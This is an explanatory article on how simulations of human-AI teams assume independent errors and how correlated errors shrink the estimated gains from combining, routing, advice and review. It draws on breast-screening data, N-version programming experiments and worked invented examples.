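# Independence assumptions in simulations of human-AI teams, and what correlated errors do to the estimated gains from delegation

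## Human-AI teams, their errors and what independence means

A human-AI team is a person and an AI model that share a task. A rule may combine their answers or split the items between them, or one may check the other's work. Analysts often use simulations to estimate how well such a team would do before anyone has seen it at work, starting from the accuracy of the person alone and of the model alone. But the result also depends on how often both are wrong on the same item. Many simulations assume that their errors are independent, meaning that the model is just as likely to be wrong on items the person gets wrong as on items the person gets right.

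Breast screening is one example. In the United Kingdom, two readers, usually specialist radiologists, assess each scan. O'Hare, in *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, puts the country's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 29%. A clinic might therefore ask whether to let a model read the scans and pass only some of them to a doctor.

A randomised trial can answer that, but slowly. The British EDITH trial plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). It compares ordinary double reading with two alternatives. In one, a model replaces the second reader. In the other, a model sorts scans by risk, and low-risk scans get one human reader instead of two. The investigators consider one extra cancer found per 1,000 women a meaningful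 difference, and detecting an effect that small requires a very large sample. Enrolment runs to November 2028. In late November 2026, Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) still described the trial in the future tense.

A simulation can be run before a live trial, at far lower cost. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 115,973 mammograms from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services to simulate using Google's model as the second reader. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. Because the doctors and the model had read the same scans, the data already included every scan on which both were wrong. An analyst who has only one accuracy figure for the model and another for doctors, from different sets of scans, must assume how much their errors overlap. That assumption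 is part of the simulation's error model, which determines when each party is wrong. Although the simulation used real scans, the researchers had to reset the model's threshold when they ran it live at 12 sites, because the new cases differed too much from the old ones.

### Four ways to arrange a team

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, write that most designs derive from three workflows: combining two answers, delegating each item to one party, and giving a person advice. Review of finished work should be listed with them, because its purpose is often to save time more than to raise accuracy.

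Combining means using a rule to turn two answers into one. Some screening schemes in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* recall a woman if either the radiologist or the model calls her scan abnormal. In others, a second specialist settles disagreements. Outside screening, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which mixed groups did better than doctors alone or models alone because the two made different errors. The gain from combining is the accuracy of the joint answer minus that of the better member, since the clinic could use that member alone.

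Delegation lets one party do all or part of a task in place of the other, and routing is delegation item by item. Usually the model answers where it is confident and the person handles the rest, called the deferred items. Nalisnick and colleagues note that online platforms moderate content this way, with a model removing obvious violations and people judging ambiguous posts. The gain has two parts, accuracy and the work the person no longer does, and both are needed to judge it. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian estimate, based on past scans, that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The size of the saving also depends on the unit used. The 32% saving in the NHS replay is a reduction in the number of readings,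 from 288,616 to 195,983 by O'Hare's figures, and it is an equal saving in time only if the remaining readings take no longer than the ones removed.

In the advice arrangement, the person sees the model's answer and then decides, as when a radiologist calls up the model's heat map during a routine read. The final answer can be one that neither would have given alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses this possibility to distinguish real interaction from mere selection between two answers. It happens, but not often. In the quiz experiment of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both of the AI answers offered. The gain is the advised person's accuracy minus the accuracy of the better of the two working alone.

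In review, a person receives a finished piece of work from the model, such as a draft report or a program, and accepts it, repairs it or sends it back. The two quantities that matter are the share of the model's errors that the person catches and the time saved compared with doing the job from scratch. Review overlaps with the other arrangements. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) built an interface in which a model split a question into parts and left the uncertain parts to a human rater. On one set of questions about culture, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters mostly reviewed its work.

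### Right and wrong, two by two

In any arrangement, it helps to sort the items by who gets them right. In an invented example with 1,000 items, a model working alone errs on 20% of them and a person working alone errs on 10%. If their errors are independent, the person errs on 10% of the 200 items the model gets wrong, the same rate as on the rest. Both are then wrong on 20 items, a joint error rate of 2%.

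| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Person wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 180 items in the top row are the model's mistakes that the person could correct, and the 80 below are the person's mistakes that the model could correct. Both are wrong on the last 20, so no rule that picks one of the two answers can get those right. A router that picked a correct answer whenever either party had one would therefore score 98%, which is the oracle ceiling. Real routers score lower because they have to predict which answer is correct.

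The two accuracies determine only the totals in this table. The number in the "both wrong" cell could be anything from 0 to 100 without changing either accuracy. At 100, the model would be wrong every time the person was, so it could not correct any of the person's errors.

Shi and colleagues filled in such a table from real answers. They had human raters and AI models judge the same 3,957 items, most of them from AI oversight tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans, and took the most common answer of three raters as the human answer. The human answer was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of items, and only the model was right on 15.5%. Both were wrong on 22.0%. Multiplying the two error rates gives 13.0%, so an analyst who had only the accuracies and assumed independence would have missed about two-fifths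 of the shared failures.

### Independence, overall and given something else

Two parties' errors are independent when learning that one of them is wrong does not change the chance that the other is. In symbols,

P(both wrong) = P(person wrong) × P(model wrong).

The usual measure of departure from independence is the error correlation, φ (phi). It is the ordinary correlation between two parties' errors, with each answer coded 1 if wrong and 0 if right. It equals the rate at which both are wrong minus the product of their individual error rates, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. φ is zero under independence and positive when errors overlap more than expected by chance. In the data of Shi and colleagues, φ was 0.41 between humans and models, lower than the 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

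Many papers instead assume conditional independence given the true answer. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) explains that, under this assumption, once you know the true answer, knowing whether the person got it right tells you nothing more about whether the model will err. For a scan, this means that the equation above holds separately among women with cancer and among women without it. The paper finds this plausible for easy items, where human errors are rare and look like noise. It is less plausible where the person and the model have trouble with the same subpopulations or visual artefacts.

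Errors can be independent given the true answer without being independent overall, and the NHS figures show how large the difference can be. Over 39 months of follow-up, the model caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%. On women without cancer, the model was right 94.3% of the time and the reader 95.2%. Both therefore err far more often when cancer is present. The detection rates, 9.33 and 7.54 per 1,000 women, imply about 17 cancers per 1,000. If the errors were independent given the truth, which is an assumption for illustration and not a finding of the study, the model and the reader would both be wrong on about 7 women in every 1,000. Multiplying their overall error rates, roughly 6.4% and 5.7%, gives fewer than 4. An analyst who confused the two assumptions would be off by a factor of nearly two, even without shared causes of error such as faint tumours or poor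 images.

Conditional independence given the item concerns errors on a single scan. The human's answer to that scan still depends partly on chance, such as who is on shift and how tired they are, and many models give varying answers to the same input. Independence given the item means that the chance variation in the human's answer is unrelated to that in the model's. Their errors can still be strongly correlated across a whole set of scans, because some scans are hard for both. The next table, also invented, uses two types of item instead of individual items and keeps the overall error rates at 20% and 10%.

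| Items | Number | Model wrong | Person wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 80 (10%) | 40 (5%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hard | 200 | 120 (60%) | 60 (30%) | 36 (18%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 40 (4%) |

The errors are independent among the easy items, where both parties are wrong 0.5% of the time (10% of 5%), and among the hard items, where both are wrong 18% of the time (60% of 30%). Over all 1,000 items, however, both are wrong 40 times, twice the 20 expected from the overall error rates if errors were independent, and φ is about 0.17. When the person is wrong, the item is more likely to be hard, and the model errs more often on hard items. If hard scans are equally common among women with and without cancer, the same correlation appears within each group, so the errors are not independent given the true answer either.

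This is shared difficulty, and the arithmetic applies generally. When errors are independent given the item, the joint error rate equals the product of the two average error rates plus the covariance, across items, between the person's chance of error and the model's. Differences in difficulty alone can make joint errors much more common than that product implies. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) studied teams of AI models whose members had to judge what a teammate would do. A statistical model that included only how hard each teammate was to read and how accurate each AI was predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. The same mechanism applies to a doctor and a model, but the multiples do not transfer because those teams included no people.

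### Complementarity

A team shows complementarity when it does better than its better member alone. Ferrario and colleagues write this as an inequality in which the team's loss, meaning its penalty for errors over a set of cases, is smaller than the person's and smaller than the model's. In the invented example, the person is 90% accurate, so a team with 88% accuracy fails, although it beats the model by eight percentage points. Ferrario and colleagues object to how much this yes-or-no test leaves out. A team passes even if it takes twice the hours to do slightly better than its better member. Two very poor judges also pass if they are slightly more accurate together than the better of them is alone.

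*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI teams did better than people alone but, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Teams tended to gain where the person was the stronger member and to lose where the AI was. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same researchers, draws on 420 mostly newer papers about generative AI and finds the same pattern, with teams 0.35 standard deviations worse than their better member. That figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments didn't measure the AI alone.

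Some teams do outperform both the people and the AI working alone. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with little more than a third for the people alone and about three quarters for the best of a team's AI models, chosen after the results were known. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results: a team's success depends on the AI's accuracy, on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has, and on how the person combines that evidence with their own. In the paper's mathematical model, a team that weighs all the evidence perfectly is never less accurate than either member, and is more accurate than both unless the AI's evidence already includes everything the person has.

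## Why simulations assume independent errors, and why separate work does not ensure them

A simulation of a human-AI team usually includes a real model, or at least a real model's scores, but a real person is harder to include. To represent the person, analysts have used a single accuracy figure, a table of error rates by class, answers that people gave earlier, or a language model told to act like a person. This choice limits how much of the overlap between the person's errors and the model's can appear in the results, but analysts often make it for other reasons, such as cost.

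### Stand-ins for the person

The simplest way to simulate a person or a model is to draw its errors at random with a fixed probability. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025), a paper about attackers who exploit people's trust in AI, does this for runs of ten tasks. The model errs on 20% of tasks and the person on 10%, as in the previous section's invented example, and the errors are drawn independently. Because the draws don't depend on the task, the simulation leaves out any real tendency for the person and the model to fail on the same tasks.

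Fan and colleagues vary the model's accuracy and the person's, separately and together, and the level of trust at which the person accepts the model's answer, but they never vary the dependence between the model's errors and the person's. This may not affect their main finding, that a few well-timed attacks can do more damage than many. Their simplified rule uses the model's answer when trust is high and the person's when it is low, and trust depends on how earlier tasks went. Because the rule doesn't depend on whether the two agree on the current task, the average error is a weighted mean of the two error rates, regardless of how much their errors overlap. The overlap would matter in the fuller version of their framework, where a distrustful user checks the model's answer against their own, because comparing the answers won't reveal a mistake that both have made.

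A table of error rates by class keeps some of the dependence between human and model errors. The table is usually a confusion matrix, which shows how often people choose each answer for each true class. Early research on learning to defer, in which a model learns when to pass an item to an expert, used crude versions of these tables. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag simulated experts who were always right on some classes of image and guessed on the rest. In 2021, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers estimated confusion matrices from real people and used them to combine human and model answers. Their method multiplies the model's probability for each class by the chance that a person would give the observed answer if that class were the true one, then rescales the results. The multiplication is valid only if the human and model answers are conditionally independent given the true class.

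Simulations still use confusion matrices. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* estimated one from 4,644 human annotations of 500 images of five everyday objects and five dog breeds, then used it to simulate people's answers to 4,054 other images. If people and models both do worse on dogs than on objects, the matrix preserves that pattern. But within a breed, the simulated person is as likely to misjudge a clear photograph as a blurred one.

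How much this loses depends on how the hard items are spread across classes. In the earlier invented example, 200 of the 1,000 items are hard and there are 40 joint errors. If the hard items make up one class and the easy items another, a simulation using a table of error rates by class gives the correct 40 joint errors. If the hard items are spread evenly over the classes, the table shows error rates of 10% for the person and 20% for the model in every class, and the simulation produces 20 joint errors, the same number as the coin gives.

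The dog-breed simulation also estimated each person's confidence, using a neural network trained on how far the annotators agreed. The AI under test was a smaller network of the same design. The simulated person may therefore be unsure about the images that are ambiguous to this kind of network, which would distort the dependence between the person and the AI rather than just weaken it.

Using recorded human answers to the same items preserves the overlap between human and model errors, whatever caused it. The replay of NHS mammograms worked this way. An analyst can still destroy the overlap by accident, for instance by shuffling the human answers across items or by drawing a new answer for each item from the person's overall accuracy. Taking the majority answer of several raters also changes the overlap, because it removes one rater's slips but keeps the mistakes that most raters make. The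 result describes a panel's performance rather than one person's. Recorded answers also usually come from people who had not seen the model's output, so they only represent teams whose members answer without seeing it.

### Language models in the person's place

A language model is an attractive substitute for a person because it can answer thousands of items overnight, but it may fail on the same items as the model under test.

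Language models do share mistakes with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong, which is different from how often both models are wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs. Among 71 models on another, the difference was 2.2 points. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often than pairs of weak ones, so using a more accurate model as a stand-in would not solve the problem.

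For that second quantity, the most useful comparison is in the data of Shi and colleagues, where φ was 0.60 between two models but 0.41 between humans and models. If an analyst had replaced their human raters with a second model of the same accuracy, whose errors correlated with the first model's at 0.60, the simulated joint error rate would be about 27%, compared with 22% observed and 13% under independence. Simulating the raters with independent coin flips therefore makes the team look more complementary than it is, while simulating them with a language model makes it look less so.

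Those models answered as themselves. Studies of simulated users give little reason to rely on a model's errors becoming more like a person's when it is asked to imitate one, though they might. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, in which a user asks an AI agent for help. The simulated users were more alike than the real ones, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong. They also often rated the agent's work more generously than people did, and a reviewer that generous would let more of the model's errors through.

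Replacing a person with a simulated user can also change what the model itself gets wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents left out or misstated information in their output 31.4% of the time with simulated users, against 12.2% to 23.6% with different groups of real users. The substitution therefore affects both columns of the error table. Neither study measured φ between a simulated person and the agent, but both give analysts reason to check simulated users against real people on the same items before trusting the error overlap they produce.

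### Reasons for assuming independence

Simulations most often assume independent errors because they lack data on how humans and models do on the same items. Model scores come from benchmarks, while human scores come from somewhere else, or from the same benchmark but only as averages. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2025) describes each worker, human or AI, by curves that give average ability at each level of difficulty. It derives one curve from human scores and another from the scores of PaLM, an older Google model, on a benchmark of 24 skills. These curves show that both workers do worse as difficulty rises, but not whether they fail together on a particular item. Methods for simulating correlated errors exist, but they need a target correlation, which separate averages don't provide.

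Independence also simplifies the mathematics. The joint error rate is just the product of the individual error rates, and formulas for retrying a task multiply the failure rates of successive attempts in the same way. Celis and colleagues assume that the random part of a worker's performance is independent from one subskill to the next, and call this assumption standard. It lets them use McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the probability that a quantity that depends on many independent parts is far from its average. They use this bound to prove that a small rise in ability can take a worker from almost certain failure at a job to almost certain success.

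They then relax the assumption, which few papers do. In the relaxed version, a worker has a general state, such as tiredness, and each subskill follows that state with probability *p* and otherwise varies on its own. Raising the chance of success from 20% to 80% takes an increase of 0.27 in the ability parameter when *p* is zero, and 0.44 when *p* is 0.4. The chance of success still jumps as ability rises, but much less abruptly. However, the shared state belongs to one worker, and their theorem about merging the strengths of two workers, which they apply to a person and an AI, still uses the independent version.

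Sometimes the authors know that the joint distribution matters and have no way to fill it in. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* models a person whose trust in an AI falls each time the AI contradicts them on items where they feel sure. The paper therefore needs the rate of disagreement. With two possible answers, a person of accuracy α and a model with error rate L, independence gives

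disagreement = αL + (1 − α)(1 − L).

The first term covers items where only the model is wrong, and the second covers items where only the person is. According to an appendix, the formula generally fails when errors are correlated, and the calculation then needs extra parameters. In an invented example, a person who errs on 10% of items and a model that errs on 20% disagree on 26% of items if their errors are independent. If both are wrong on 4% of items instead of 2%, they disagree on 22%. If the person errs only where the model does, they disagree on 10%. Since trust in this framework is one minus the rate of disagreement, assuming independence makes the simulated person trust the model less than a real person with overlapping errors would.

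The second problem in the derivation is that the paper assumes errors are independent given the true answer, but then treats them as independent overall. That step is valid only if at least one of the person and the model is equally accurate on both classes, and in the NHS screening data neither was.

Finally, setting φ to zero is hard to defend as the neutral choice when nothing is known. In the invented example, the joint error rate could be anything from 0% to 10%, which puts φ between about −0.17 and 0.67. Independence gives a joint error rate of 2%, near the favourable end of the range, and an analyst with no information would have no reason to pick that over 5%.

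### Why separate work leaves errors correlated

These reasons often rest on an intuition that because the person and the model work apart and reason differently, their mistakes should be unrelated. In software engineering, the early case for N-version programming rested on a similar hope, that programmers who worked separately would make different mistakes. In this method, several teams write the same program without conferring, and the finished versions run side by side and vote, so that two correct versions outvote a faulty third. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with many versions of a program again, now that language models can write them cheaply.

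Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why separate work is not enough, and Littlewood and Miller generalised the result in 1989. Their idea was to give every input its own probability of failure. For a human-AI team, let h(x) be the chance that the person gets item x wrong and m(x) the chance that the model does. These are the difficulty functions. Suppose the two really do work separately, so that on any given item their errors are independent. Then

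P(both wrong on item x) = h(x) × m(x).

The joint error rate is the average of this product over all items. The average of a product is not, in general, the product of the averages. The difference between them is, by definition, the covariance, which gives the rule stated in the previous section:

joint error rate = (person's error rate) × (model's error rate) + Cov(h, m).

The derivation holds if items that are harder than average for one party tend to be harder than average for the other, even if the parties never communicate and have different training.

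The invented example with easy and hard items illustrates the formula. On the easy 80% of items, the person's error rate is 5 percentage points below their average, and the model's is 10 points below its average. On the hard 20%, the rates are 20 and 40 points above average. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.02. Adding this to the product of the average error rates, also 0.02, gives the 4% in the table.

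Eckhardt and Lee considered versions produced by the same process, so the versions share one difficulty function. The covariance is then a variance, which cannot be negative. Two programmers, or two radiologists, drawn from the same pool will on average fail together as often as independence implies if all items are equally hard, and more often if some are harder than others. Littlewood and Miller allowed the two processes to differ, in which case the covariance can have either sign. Suppose, in the invented example, that the 200 items that are hard for the person and the 200 that are hard for the model do not overlap. The error rates stay at 10% and 20%, but the person and the model are both wrong on 15 items in 1,000, compared with 20 under independence.

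A person and a model work differently, so we cannot determine from theory alone whether their errors correlate positively or negatively. Shi and colleagues observed a positive φ, which suggests that shared difficulty has a larger effect than these differences, at least on tasks like theirs.

The formula includes the covariance but omits any additional dependence that arises within an item. If the reference answer is wrong, both parties can answer correctly and be marked wrong. If a file is corrupted in transit, both may see the same damaged scan. If the person sees the model's answer first, the model's error can cause the person's.

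### Dependence that a simulation contains without stating it

The same formula can be applied to published simulations, because a simulation that draws the two parties' results separately may still give them a common difficulty. Zanardelli (2025), in *The human-machine paradox*, simulated 57.6 million task executions to find out when a firm benefits from using a person, a machine or both. For each task, the program picks a low, medium or high difficulty level, then draws the person's and the machine's performance separately from the distributions for that level. Performance is a score from 0 to 1 rather than just right or wrong.

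In the first of two experiments, the person's average score is 0.69 on easy tasks, 0.56 on medium ones and 0.47 on hard ones. The machine's averages are 0.83, 0.67 and 0.33. Both fall as difficulty rises, so the scores are correlated across the whole set of tasks, although the correlation within each difficulty level is zero. The overall correlation is about a third, calculated here for illustration from these averages and the reported spreads.

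The effect of the missing correlation within a level depends on how the simulation combines the two scores. In the version most favourable to teams, it takes the higher score and multiplies it by a bonus of up to two. Positive correlation between the scores reduces the average of the higher one. For the hard tasks, treating the scores as roughly normal, a correlation of 0.5 within the level would lower that average from about 0.52 to 0.50. The bonus, which averages about 1.5, matters far more. Zanardelli's headline result for hard tasks, an average economic value of 0.22 for the team against 0.08 for the person and 0.03 for the machine, comes from this version. When the simulation averages the two scores instead, the team's value is slightly negative. The headline result therefore depends mainly on the assumed bonus, and an analyst testing it should start with that assumption.

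Deliberately building overlapping errors into a simulation has its own difficulties. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation Between Error-Prone AI and Human Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) replaced the person with a cognitive model that learns from remembered experience. This model and an AI agent shared a grid of cells, and a manager program chose which of them made each move towards a goal. Each agent had some cells where only it could err, and there were other cells where either could. In the main results, each agent erred a quarter of the time in its own error cells.

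Fuchs and colleagues used equal numbers of the three kinds of error cell and made the task harder by adding more, until error cells filled 87.5% of the open grid. Adding cells also changed the correlation between errors. If every open cell counts equally, the covariance formula implies that joint errors are twice as common as under independence when error cells fill three-eighths of the open grid. At three-quarters, the errors are exactly uncorrelated, and above that they are slightly negatively correlated. A comparison of the easy and hard grids would therefore mix the effects of difficulty and dependence.

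### Twenty-seven programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether people working separately make independent errors. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program.

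Six of the versions never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed, and on two of those inputs eight versions did. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the expected number of inputs with two or more failures would have been about 130.

Errors can be correlated even when items are easy, which is where independence is argued to be a safe assumption. Almost all of the million inputs were easy for these programs, and failures were rare, but the failures were concentrated on the same few inputs. When errors are rare, the product of two error rates is tiny, so even a small covariance can be many times larger than that product.

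In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later traced the joint failures to the code. Some came from programmers who had made the same logical mistake. Others came from different mistakes, in different parts of the program, that the same unusual inputs exposed. A doctor and a model can likewise miss the same tumour for unrelated reasons, the doctor because it is faint and the model because its training data had few similar tumours. Showing that two parties reason differently is therefore only weak evidence that they fail on different items.

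Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one problem and used student programmers, and they limited their conclusion to that problem. The factor of ten therefore can't be assumed to hold for other teams. But the experiment does show that separate work does not ensure independent errors, since the programmers worked apart and each did well, yet their errors were far from independent.

### Readers and computer aids

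Software-reliability researchers in London extended the analysis from programs to people and machines. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) studied a mammogram reader who works with a computer aid that marks suspicious areas on the film. If the reader and the aid search separately, and the team misses a cancer only when both overlook it, the covariance formula applies unchanged.

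In practice the reader sees the marks, so the reader's chance of a miss depends on whether the aid has found the cancer. Call it a(x) when the aid has marked the cancer in case x and b(x) when it hasn't, and let t(x) = b(x) − a(x). This difference measures how much the reader depends on the aid in that case. With m(x) as the aid's chance of a miss, averaging over cases gives

team's miss rate = average of a + (aid's miss rate) × (average of t) + Cov(m, t).

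The last term is large when the aid tends to fail on the cancers for which the reader needs it most. The overall accuracies of the reader and the aid are not enough to determine whether this happens.

Two improvements that raise a model's benchmark score equally can therefore help a team by very different amounts. In the invented example with easy and hard items, a developer could remove 40 of the model's 200 errors either by halving its error rate on easy items or by cutting its error rate on hard items from 60% to 40%. Both changes raise the model's accuracy from 80% to 84%, but the first reduces the joint errors from 40 to 38, and the second reduces them to 28.

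The group then studied real readers. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues combined statistical modelling with experiments and observation of screening at work. They found that the aid could help in some cases and harm in others even when its average effect was negligible. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms both with and without computer support.

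The aid raised detection by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 readers who were less able to tell cancers from healthy tissue, on 45 relatively easy cancers, most of which it had marked. It lowered detection by 14.5 percentage points among the six best readers on 15 difficult cancers, though with so few readers and cancers, the 95% confidence interval for that drop runs from about 3 to 26 points. A simulation that uses one accuracy for all readers and one for the aid could not have produced either result, because both depend on which readers examined which cancers and on what the aid had marked.

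## How shared errors change the accuracy a team can reach

The joint error rate depends on the two error rates and on φ. Write e_H for the person's error rate and e_M for the model's. Rearranging the definition of φ gives

P(both wrong) = e_H × e_M + φ × √[e_H(1 − e_H) × e_M(1 − e_M)].

The second term is the covariance of the errors. In the invented example from the earlier sections, where the person errs on 10% of items and the model on 20%, the square root is 0.12, so each 0.1 increase in φ raises the joint error rate by 1.2 percentage points. The rate is 2% when φ is 0 and 6.8% when φ is 0.4. At the largest possible φ, about 0.67, the rate reaches 10%, and the model errs on every item the person gets wrong.

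For φ to reach 1, the two would have to err on exactly the same items, which requires equal error rates. If the better member errs at rate e_b and the worse member at rate e_w, the largest possible value is

φ_max = √[e_b(1 − e_w) / (e_w(1 − e_b))].

A φ that looks small can mean that errors overlap almost completely. If a person errs on 2% of items and a model on 30%, φ cannot exceed 0.22. At a φ of 0.2, the model is wrong on 94% of the items the person gets wrong.

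An analyst who knows only the two accuracies can still put limits on the joint error rate:

max(0, e_H + e_M − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(e_H, e_M).

The lower limit is above zero only when the two error rates add up to more than 100%, because the errors then can't all fall on different items. In the NHS screening data, the model missed 45.9% of cancers and the first reader missed 56.3%, so the share missed by both must be between 2.2% and 45.9%. If their errors were independent, that share would be 25.8%.

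If two parties each err on 1% of items, the rate at which both err on the same item can range from 0% to 1%. If their errors are independent, that rate is 0.01%, near the bottom of the range. A correlation (φ) of only 0.1 between their errors raises it to 0.11%, eleven times as much.

### The oracle ceiling

The oracle ceiling is 100% minus the joint error rate. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues derive how far this lies above the better member. The ceiling equals the model's accuracy plus the share of items that only the person gets right. It also equals the person's accuracy plus the share that only the model gets right. The gain over the better member is therefore the smaller of those two shares. If C is the covariance of the errors, the shares are

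only the person right = (1 − e_H) × e_M − C

only the model right = e_H × (1 − e_M) − C.

Both shrink one for one with C. As long as the two accuracies stay the same, one more item that both get wrong means one fewer in each disagreement cell and one more that both get right. For the invented example, the figures are:

| φ | Both wrong | Only the person right | Only the model right (gain over the person) | Oracle ceiling |
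|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| 0 | 2% | 18% | 8% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 4.4% | 15.6% | 5.6% | 95.6% |
| 0.4 | 6.8% | 13.2% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Raising φ from 0 to 0.4 lowers the ceiling by less than five points, but that is 60% of the gain expected under independence, because the person alone already scores 90%. In general, a positive φ removes a fraction φ/φ_max of that gain. When the parties are equally accurate, φ_max is 1, so the fraction lost is φ.

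In Shi and colleagues' data, shared errors removed about two-fifths of the potential gain over Sonnet alone. If errors were independent, the team could reach at most 87.0% accuracy, which is 21.7 points above Sonnet alone, but the observed maximum was 78.0%.

If a real router picks the right answer in a share q of the disagreements, its accuracy is the share of items that both parties get right plus q times the share on which they disagree. The router beats the better member only if q exceeds the share of disagreements in which that member is right. When the two accuracies differ, correlated errors raise this threshold. In the invented example, the person is right in 69% of disagreements if errors are independent and in 80% if φ is 0.4. The percentage rises because correlation reduces the share of items that only the person gets right and the smaller share that only the AI gets right by the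 same amount, which is a larger proportion of the smaller share.

Suppose a router picks correctly in 85% of disagreements, whatever φ is. Its accuracy is 4.1 points higher than the person's if their errors and the AI's are independent, 0.7 points higher at a φ of 0.4, and lower than the person's once φ passes 0.49. If the true φ were 0.4, an analyst who assumed independent errors would overstate the router's gain more than fivefold, but the oracle's gain only two and a half times.

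### Votes, alarms and averages

Under some rules for combining answers, the team's accuracy doesn't depend on φ. Suppose two parties answer yes-or-no questions and a coin toss settles their disagreements. The team is right whenever both are right and in half of the disagreements. Adding these two rates cancels the joint error rate and leaves the mean of the two accuracies. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses this result as a step in a proof. In the invented example, the team scores 85% at any φ, five points below the person.

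In screening, correlation between the reader's and the model's errors can reduce one kind of team error while increasing another. If a woman is recalled when either the reader or the model flags her scan, the team misses a cancer only when both miss it. With the NHS error rates, this rule would catch 74% of cancers if errors were independent among women with cancer, and 64% if φ in that group were 0.4. Among women without cancer, the same change in φ would lower the share recalled from 10.2% to 8.2%, because more of the false alarms would fall on the same women. These figures are illustrative because φ within each group is assumed. Under a rule that recalls a woman only when both flag her scan, correlation raises both detection and false alarms.

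The classic result on majority votes is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. Three independent voters who are each 80% accurate are all right 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always fail together, the majority is right 80% of the time.

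Between these cases, φ alone doesn't determine the majority's accuracy. Suppose all three voters fail together on 10% of items and each fails alone on a further 10%. The majority is then right on 90% of items, slightly more than under independence. Now suppose exactly two voters fail at a time, with each pair failing on a different 10% of items. The majority is then right on only 70%, which is worse than any single voter's 80%. Yet φ is 0.375 for every pair in both cases. An analyst who simulates a person voting with two models therefore needs the full pattern of joint errors, including how often all three are wrong. If the two models always give the same answer, the person's vote never changes the result.

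Shared difficulty also limits how much extra voters can improve accuracy. In another invented case, each voter is right 95% of the time on the easy four-fifths of items and 20% of the time on the hard fifth, which again averages 80%. For any given item, voters' errors are independent. A majority vote is right 81.5% of the time with three voters and 81.1% with five. Accuracy falls towards 80% as more voters join, because the majority in a large group is almost always right on the easy items and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

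For numerical estimates the usual rule is to average. If two unbiased estimates have the same error variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average's error = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging two equally good estimates halves the error variance if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, 70% of the variance remains, and at a correlation of 1, all of it remains. Averaging therefore reduces the variance at any correlation below 1.

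### Is there a critical correlation?

There is no single correlation above which an analyst should always abandon the team, but a plain average does have a cut-off when the estimates are not equally good. If the standard deviation of the model's error is 1.5 times that of the person's, the average beats the person only when ρ is below 0.25.

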